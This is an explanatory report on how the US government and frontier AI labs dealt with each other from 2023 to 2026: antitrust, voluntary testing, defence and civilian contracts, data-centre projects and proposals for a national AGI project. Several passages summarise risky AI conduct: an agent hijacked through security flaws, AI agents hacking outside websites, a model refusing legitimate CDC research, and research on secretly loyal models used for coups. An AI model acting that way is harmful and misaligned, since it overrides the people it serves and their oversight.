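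Companies have also agreed to hold back technology that would have made people safer. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as joint research. The case ended in a consent decree that prohibited the agreement.

Different kinds of cooperation therefore carry very different risks. This table applies the general rules to AI labs, but courts have not yet ruled on most of these situations.

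| What the labs might do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Set and publish their own limits separately | Low | They have not agreed on anything |
| Jointly ask Congress for binding limits | Low | The law protects joint appeals to government |
| Warn one another about attacks or dangerous behaviour | Fairly low | The information need not reveal prices or product plans |
| Write a common safety test | Moderate | It could be useful, or could exclude smaller competitors |
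| Agree not to release a model that fails the test | High | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy |
| Agree on release dates or a slower pace of training | Very high | The labs would stop competing on speed and quality |

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield had warned in a 2021 article that EU competition law could apply to some of the cooperation that AI safety researchers recommend, and suggested ways for companies to reduce the risk.

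Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they seek an order against the alleged slowdown and three times their losses. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their evidence comes almost entirely from public statements. The subscribers say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, but do not claim that the companies' safety fears are false.

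Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead.

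The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay may later make separate decisions, and Lehane's statement would matter less if the companies had discussed safety methods without agreeing on a pace. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult because nobody knows what models the companies would otherwise have released.

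### The request for an exemption

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from such suits that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay described a considerably narrower waiver for conversations.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July proposal from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let labs share information about threats. The proposal would not cover an agreement about release dates. Congress made a similar exception for cybersecurity warnings in 2015, but it had not enacted any exemption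 for AI safety when the subscribers sued in September.

Ferguson was hostile to an exemption from the start. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are on the other side of the debate because they want safety talks to happen, but they too call the request for an exemption a ruse.

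Their suspicion has an economic basis. Korinek and Vipra calculate that if competitors agreed to keep each model current for two years instead of one, each would need only half as many users to recover its training costs. The labs could therefore profit from a slowdown even if they proposed it sincerely. But developers outside the agreement, including the Chinese makers of open-weight models, are only months behind. Their competition would limit both how long the labs could profit from a joint delay and how long the delay could keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

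Most antitrust specialists who have commented want measures short of an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a small group of unnamed experts, most of whom opposed a new law but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competitors. Another thought that even official guidance should not weigh safety against competition, because other social goals would soon be weighed too. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

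The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. Either would reassure the labs about the government, but subscribers could still sue, and the labs would need a law to protect them from private suits.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The president could try to use it for an AI slowdown without waiting for Congress, but Trump has rejected the labs' calls for regulation and described efforts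 to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

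## 2023 to 2025: voluntary testing, government contracts and shared infrastructure

While competition authorities examined how the labs paid for their computing, other parts of the US government started to work with the labs. Officials tested new models, bought AI software and helped companies find land and electricity for data centres. Congress passed no major law for any of this, and the government relied mostly on the companies' consent. The companies usually agreed because each side had something the other wanted.

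### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the same eight promises to President Joe Biden's White House. They would test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would also guard unreleased models against theft and find ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The other four promises were to publish what their models could and could not do, let outsiders report flaws, study social harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

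The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available. A company that broke a promise faced no specific penalty, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The administration reached the agreement within months, whereas a law might have taken years. The agreement gave the companies a public endorsement of work that several of them were already doing, and an early say in what later rules might require.

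In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the promises. The average score was just over half of the available points, and most companies earned none for protecting their models from theft. A low score means that outsiders had no good way to check whether a company kept its promises. The company may still have kept them, since a careful company would not publish every detail of its security.

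### The reporting rule of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that made some of this disclosure compulsory. It relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to collect information from industry, which officials had mostly used to survey defence suppliers. The order applied to any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

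The main threshold was high for its time. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips would need almost four months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

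Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model, who held its trained parameters and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, had to report the clusters' location and size. No one needed permission to train or release a model, but critics objected that Biden was stretching a law about wartime production to cover software that companies were developing for ordinary customers.

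In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Few models, if any, had crossed the threshold by then, so there is little evidence of how useful the reports would have been. The Cairo Review argues that the rule mattered anyway, because it normalised the idea that the state should have unusual insight into frontier models and large clusters.

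### Testing models before release

The voluntary arrangements outlasted the compulsory one. In late 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within its standards agency, NIST. The institute signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. These gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it worked with Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

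The labs got expert testing without paying for it, and sometimes knowledge they could not legally obtain elsewhere. Much information about nuclear weapons is still "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, so a private lab cannot easily check whether its model could reveal dangerous nuclear information. From 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, test Claude for this risk. The two then built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, which was right about 96 per cent of the time in early tests.

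Government testers also find ordinary security flaws. In 2025 they discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for regulation and censorship. FedScoop reported that its main role appeared largely unchanged. In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change that the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards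 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous request shows little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

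The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It cannot stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 offered the labs another voluntary way to give the government early access.

The testing centre is also small and unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre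 still had no permanent head, and two former officials said its leaders had been asked to report informally to the White House.

### Selling to the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI tools for its work. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a top-secret clearance for its facilities. Since March 2025 it had supplied special models, called Claude Gov, through its partners' platforms. These models came with a monitoring system that scored the risk of each request, but the system could not block anything and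 Anthropic could not see the scores.

Anthropic's terms of use let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon was doing. The relationship broke down in 2026 when the Pentagon insisted on removing the limits.

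The Pentagon got models, adapted for classified work, that it could not have built itself. The clearance was probably worth more to Anthropic than the money, since its sales were already running at several billion dollars a year in mid-2025. A competitor without a clearance might have to wait more than a year before it could bid for the same work.

### Almost free for civilian agencies

The labs offered civilian agencies even lower prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced a series of these offers in August and September 2025.

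| Company | Product | Price per agency | Length of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude | $1 | One year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Until the end of 2026 |
| xAI | Grok | $0.42 | 18 months |

Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for a year to agencies that already paid for its most expensive office software. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch.

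At these prices the labs were paying to win the federal government as a customer. It employs more than two million civilians, and an office that has built its routines around one assistant may keep it when the price goes up. Agencies had some protection because, with four competing offers, they could try several products cheaply before choosing. Smaller companies had more reason to worry, since they could not afford to give their software away to the government.

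A cheap product may also need adapting, because safeguards that make sense for the public can hinder officials whose job is to study dangerous diseases. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, and it refused some of their requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.

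### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances, and Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that it would borrow part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders.

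The government put in no money. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity, and he publicized the project. In return, he could announce an enormous investment on his second day in office.

The joint venture was slow to start. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, at one point it had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. "Stargate" became a name for a group of OpenAI data centres with different owners. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counted seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, close to New York City's peak electricity demand. Oracle was due to own the computing hardware at five sites and SoftBank at two.

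| Site | Planned power (gigawatts) | Latest reported progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September, the others probably running by November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | No computing online in July |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction in September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | First building going up in March |
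| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work in February |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared by February |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Abilene site had cost $31.2 billion by November 2026. That was about 6 per cent of the announced total, almost halfway through the four-year period, but the figure excludes spending on the unfinished sites. Most of those sites should open by the end of 2028 if construction goes to plan. Plans have already changed at Abilene, where OpenAI dropped an expansion and Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

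Builders began clearing land at Abilene in mid-2024, more than seven months before the White House announcement, so the government deserves little credit for the only Stargate site that was running by late 2026. It may have done more to speed up the later sites, but their main difficulties have been money, equipment and electricity. Developers are building dedicated gas power plants for at least three sites to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

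### Federal land in Ohio

The government has contributed more directly to another OpenAI project. In 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 federal sites where it might invite companies to build data centres, as CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports. One was a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In July 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centres.

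Under the deal described in the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), the department leases land at the Ohio site to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, which will build up to 10 gigawatts of data centres and as much new power generation. SB Energy pays $4.2 billion for power lines and substations, makes spare electricity available to the public grid and pays for a faster clean-up of the old plant. Japan is providing another $33.3 billion for gas power under a trade and investment agreement that Trump negotiated. The US government is therefore supplying land and foreign capital, but the published terms do not reserve any of the computing power for it.

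In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there. The company will pay for each part only when it becomes available, beginning with 800 megawatts in 2028. At the end of 2026 none of the capacity was running, and construction is expected to continue until 2032.

SB Energy is taking a risk by signing a long lease with OpenAI, which still relies on investors' money. Nvidia has taken on much of this risk because the site will use only its chips. It has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

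In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's data centres. She withdrew the remark after public criticism, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission connects the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, with their supercomputers and decades of scientific data, to AI models and automated experiments. It is meant to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials. The department gets its general-purpose models from the companies that make them and is not trying to build a competitor to Claude or ChatGPT.

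In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. In February 2026 it started a consortium of laboratories, companies and universities, and it announced that members had promised more than $800 million in support by July (Department of Energy, 2026). The companies contribute models, chips and engineers. They gain access to scientists with hard problems and to data that isn't available online, which could help them improve their products.

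The department has struck a different kind of deal for some of its new supercomputers. Under an agreement with the chipmaker AMD worth about $1 billion, announced in October 2025, the department provides the site at Oak Ridge, and the companies provide the machines and much of the money. The two sides share the computing power, whereas the government received none in Ohio.

The Genesis Mission executive order gave the Department of Energy 270 days to demonstrate a working platform for at least one scientific problem, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. After several delays, officials met the deadline about a month early by playing a demonstration video at a hotel in Washington on 22 July 2026. FedScoop (2026) reported that around 278 research teams would get access. By October the mission included 297 projects, according to the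 department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

These figures measure how much the department has started and are little evidence of scientific results. Money is also a problem, and Darío Gil, the mission's director, has spent months asking Congress for more (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

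### Knowledge, dependence and capture

Supporters of partnership argue that a government cannot make good decisions about a technology it does not understand, and that a company will probably show more to a partner than to an opponent.

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can shape it to their advantage. Capture can happen without bribery, since officials may depend on a company's data, hope to work there one day, or gradually come to share its view of the problem. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024, and most thought AI companies could influence policy by setting the agenda and by lobbying. About half also mentioned the companies' control over information.

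Dependence is a different problem, because even honest officials with no sympathy for a company may be unable to act against it if they cannot replace what it sells them.

The testing agreements are the supporters' best evidence. Government experts have examined unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which no outsider could do without the labs' help, and have found flaws that the labs then fixed. But they see only what the labs agree to show them, and a lab can legally withdraw from its agreement. The 2023 rule gave officials a right to some of the same information. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene data centre can do about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, 20 times the level at which the rule would have required its owner to report it. Epoch AI had to base this estimate on satellite images, company statements and public filings.

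The centre's small budget makes it easier for companies to influence its work. The maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement would have funded the centre for 20 years. The centre gets help with its tests from companies such as Scale AI, which published a benchmark for chemical risks in October 2026 through a partnership with the centre (Alder, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Meta, which develops its own models, owns 49 per cent of Scale. It is awkward for a regulator's measuring tools to come from a company that a model developer partly owns, although this does not make the benchmark biased and other chemists can check it.

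The centre's silence since June 2026 looks less like capture by the labs. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften its findings to please the industry, but the reported instruction to stop publishing came from the administration, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since it might prefer a friendly federal tester to strict state laws. Either way, the public can no longer tell whether the tests are finding serious problems or the labs are fixing them.

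The Pentagon avoided depending on one lab by signing with four. This let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tell Anthropic in February 2026 that he had "many other vendors to choose from". But the court found that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after cutting it off, and that the government was later discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic, but it evidently did not want to lose access to some of the best models. Its only alternative to the frontier labs as a group was open-weight models that were months behind.

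In infrastructure, the companies have so far mostly depended on the government, because they need land, permits and power. The government has avoided lending to them or guaranteeing their debts, so taxpayers would not directly lose money if OpenAI failed. But it now has an interest in the Ohio project's success, because the site's developer is paying to clean up the Energy Department's old uranium plant there. OpenAI is the site's main tenant, so restricting its business could hurt the project.

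## 2024 to 2026: arguments for and against a government-led AI project

The partnerships of 2023 to 2025 left private companies in charge of building frontier models. From 2024, several writers and one official commission argued that the government should lead this work. Their arguments mainly concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. Critics replied that a national project would provoke China and give a few people too much power. Others expected the government to gradually gain control of the labs without owning any of them.

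### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a state project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. His argument is mostly a forecast that the government will not let a start-up develop a decisive weapon, whatever people in San Francisco would prefer, but he also thinks a state project is the least bad option. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI smarter than themselves. He says OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he sent its board a memo about poor security (Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). After publishing the essay, he founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

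His most concrete argument is that spies could steal a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, or the methods that produced them. He estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a competitor who missed four years of discoveries would need 100 times as much computing to keep up. By comparison, he thinks American chip controls might triple China's computing costs.

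The security chapter of Situational Awareness describes what it might take to keep out a determined intelligence service. Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in sealed rooms built for classified material, and no one could run code without a second person's approval. Companies could do some of this, but they cannot give their staff security clearances or threaten to jail them for leaks. They also have a commercial reason to do too little. A lab slowed by 10 per cent because of strict security loses ground to its competitors, even though the country would be better off if research were slightly slower but safe from theft.

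Aschenbrenner also asks who should command a superintelligence. Chief executives answer to boards, but OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman within days of dismissing him in 2023. He would rather rely on elected government, courts and an army whose generals refuse illegal orders, because these institutions have lasted for centuries.

The arguments about competition with China and about safety are connected. If the United States led China by a year or two, it could delay a training run that looked dangerous, but with a lead of only a month or two it would be under pressure to continue. A single project could pool chips and scientists to build a longer lead, then use some of that time for safety work. Competing labs would find it hard to agree to do the same.

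Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, with a core team of a few hundred people at a secure site. The government would work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, and he did not expect the Army to employ the researchers. The companies could later sell civilian products. In ownership, this is much closer to soft nationalisation than to the atomic programme.

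### His dates and what happened

| What Aschenbrenner expected | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Around 2026 or 2027 | An official commission proposed one in November 2024 |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Before the project starts | Companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside websites |
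| The leading labs merge into a national effort | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No merger, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public |
| Congress votes trillions of dollars for chips and power | As the project starts | No such vote |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | As the project starts | No such coalition |
| AI speeds up its own development and reaches superintelligence | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |

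Dubach checked the essay against events up to May 2026 and found that its technical forecasts had done well. Aschenbrenner had predicted, for example, that models would work on a problem for a long time before answering and that electricity would limit data centre construction. His political forecasts had mostly failed. He expected the government to guard the technology more closely, but in 2025 it scrapped planned worldwide chip export rules, approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and agreed to let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

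Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028, so he could still be right about the merger. But one reason for it has weakened, because the labs have not needed Congress to pay for their computers. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats his figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of national output at their peak, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy. The OECD forecasts that capital spending by the five largest US technology companies in 2026 will be more than six times that.

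He also expected American labs to move years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open models to fall a couple of years behind. But at the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were only about three months behind. This small gap supports his complaint about security if Chinese labs kept up by stealing, but if they mostly worked out the methods themselves, tighter security would not have held them back for long.

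### The commission's proposal

A national project became an official recommendation in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report to Congress. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to their chairman (Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*).

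The commission mainly proposed that the government buy from private companies. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, to the supplies these companies needed. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so ordinary customers for AI chips could have faced a long wait.

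One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to contract with AI companies, as the atomic and moon programmes had contracted with industry. The commission left the details to the executive branch. It did not propose merging the labs, and its recommendation did not include Aschenbrenner's plans for security or a chain of command.

The case for racing was also weak, since the commission had itself found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. Kuiken responded that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. That is a reason to want the United States to win, but winning would not help if the American government could not control the system.

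Congress did not create the programme, and the Genesis Mission of 2025 is not an attempt to build AGI.

### One project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined how merging the Western labs would affect racing, security and the concentration of power in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concluded, with great uncertainty, that the merger would probably do more harm than good.

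A merger would end the race between American labs, though competition has some benefits for safety. Labs examine one another's models and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulation could restrain the race without a merger.

A government-led project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling every lab's chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to be careful near the end of the race. But a large state project might be slower and less inventive than several companies, and China might respond by merging its own labs. Pausing a project that Congress had created to win the race could also be politically difficult.

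A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably try harder and start sooner. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than separate labs would. Forethought points out that the government could help several labs protect themselves, or require them to. This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, because the measures on his list need the government's help but hardly any of them need the labs to merge.

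The government's own record on security is mixed too. Soviet spies stole the atomic bomb's design from the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party). It favours more government involvement but accepts that a national project would be hard to secure.

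Forethought worries most about concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up, so the public gets to use them. A single project could keep its best models for itself. It would also work closely with the president, and no other lab would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing.

In a 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained how someone might use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. The paper describes three ways around them:

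- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone secretly trains a model to be loyal to them, and the government then installs it throughout the armed forces without knowing.
- A small group keeps sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

Aschenbrenner has the same fear about company chief executives, which is partly why he wants the government in charge. But he relies on generals to refuse illegal orders, and that safeguard would disappear if AI did their work. Having several labs would mean more potential plotters, but also more people who could notice a hidden loyalty and resist. All of these arguments, including Aschenbrenner's case for a single chain of command, are about systems that do not exist yet.

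Some supporters of a state project reply that centralisation is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought disagrees. It argues that if AGI earned more than twice its training cost, two developers could split the revenue equally and both cover their costs.

In an intermediate design, a government project could carry out only pre-training and safety tests, then supply slightly weaker models to competing companies to adapt and sell. Forethought likes the idea but asks what would keep such a project within its limits once it was extremely powerful. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes there will be such a project and proposes seven safety features for it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a joint project of several governments, which would spread control more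 widely but would require them to agree.

### How rivals might respond

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would not let an American project finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. They reason that the United States could dominate China if the project succeeded, and that China would suffer with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their AI.

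China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project. It could start by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because each side could wreck the other's project fairly easily.

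Putting the data centre underground would not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A large share of the top researchers are also Chinese nationals, so excluding them for security reasons would deprive the project of some of the people it most needed.

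This is a serious objection to an open race for supremacy, but it applies to private labs too, since China would have the same reason to fear a superintelligence built by OpenAI. A government project adds a public statement of intent, which might lead to an earlier attack.

The nuclear comparison is also inexact. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas here one side would have to attack first, based on its own estimate of how close the other was to superintelligence. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what is being trained inside it. A government that overestimated its rival's progress could start an unnecessary conflict, and one that underestimated it would act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the risk of escalation and recommend more openness about data centres and clear warnings about what would provoke a response.

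### Control without a takeover

A different prediction is soft nationalisation, in which the government adds controls over AI labs as earlier ones prove too weak. On this view, the government wants to prevent some uses of AI, secure others for itself and keep the technology from its rivals more than it wants to own a lab. It can do each of these with a narrower power that costs less than ownership and is easier to defend in court. These powers range from light to heavy, and many have precedents in other industries.

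| What the government controls | Lighter version | Heavier version | American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Early access to new models | Officials permanently based in the lab | Resident inspectors at nuclear power stations |
| Management | Government advisers | Government appoints directors and executives | Mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Research | Reports on large training runs | A licence for each run, or a ban | Pause on funding for some risky virus research, 2014 |
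| Customers | Identity checks | Government approves each major customer | Licences to export weapons |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on travel and on changing jobs | Manhattan Project |
| Ownership | A minority stake or golden share | Purchase of the whole company | General Motors, 2009; the railway company Conrail, 1976 |

The theory's weakness is that nearly any policy can count as a step. Governments inspect restaurants and license pharmacies without anyone calling it nationalisation. The term is useful only if government control keeps growing and extends to decisions that companies normally make themselves, such as what to build and whom to serve. The theory also assumes that officials stay fairly calm. If they believed that superintelligence was close and could kill millions of people, the cost and legal difficulty of a takeover might no longer deter them.

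The Cairo Review set out a more specific version in June 2026, with three stages before any outright takeover:

1. **Visibility.** Developers must report on their models, tests, computing clusters and safety incidents.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government has a say in risky releases, and in who may use the most capable models.
3. **Operational integration.** Labs develop some models in secret, depend on defence contracts and give the government priority in a crisis.

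The United States has not gone through these stages in order. Compulsory reporting, which belongs in the first stage, ended in January 2025. By the middle of that year Anthropic was supplying special models for classified work, which belongs in the third stage. The government did not restrict access to one of Anthropic's public models until 2026. Officials seem to have used whatever power suited the immediate problem, so the stages work better as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable.

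The Cairo Review also names four events that could push the government further:

- A model becomes dangerously good at something like hacking, biology or AI research, especially if its own developer says that it is unsafe to release.
- Officials learn about a major advance too late, or cannot test it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and want guaranteed access, with the power to override a company's limits.
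- China makes a breakthrough, or combines advanced models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

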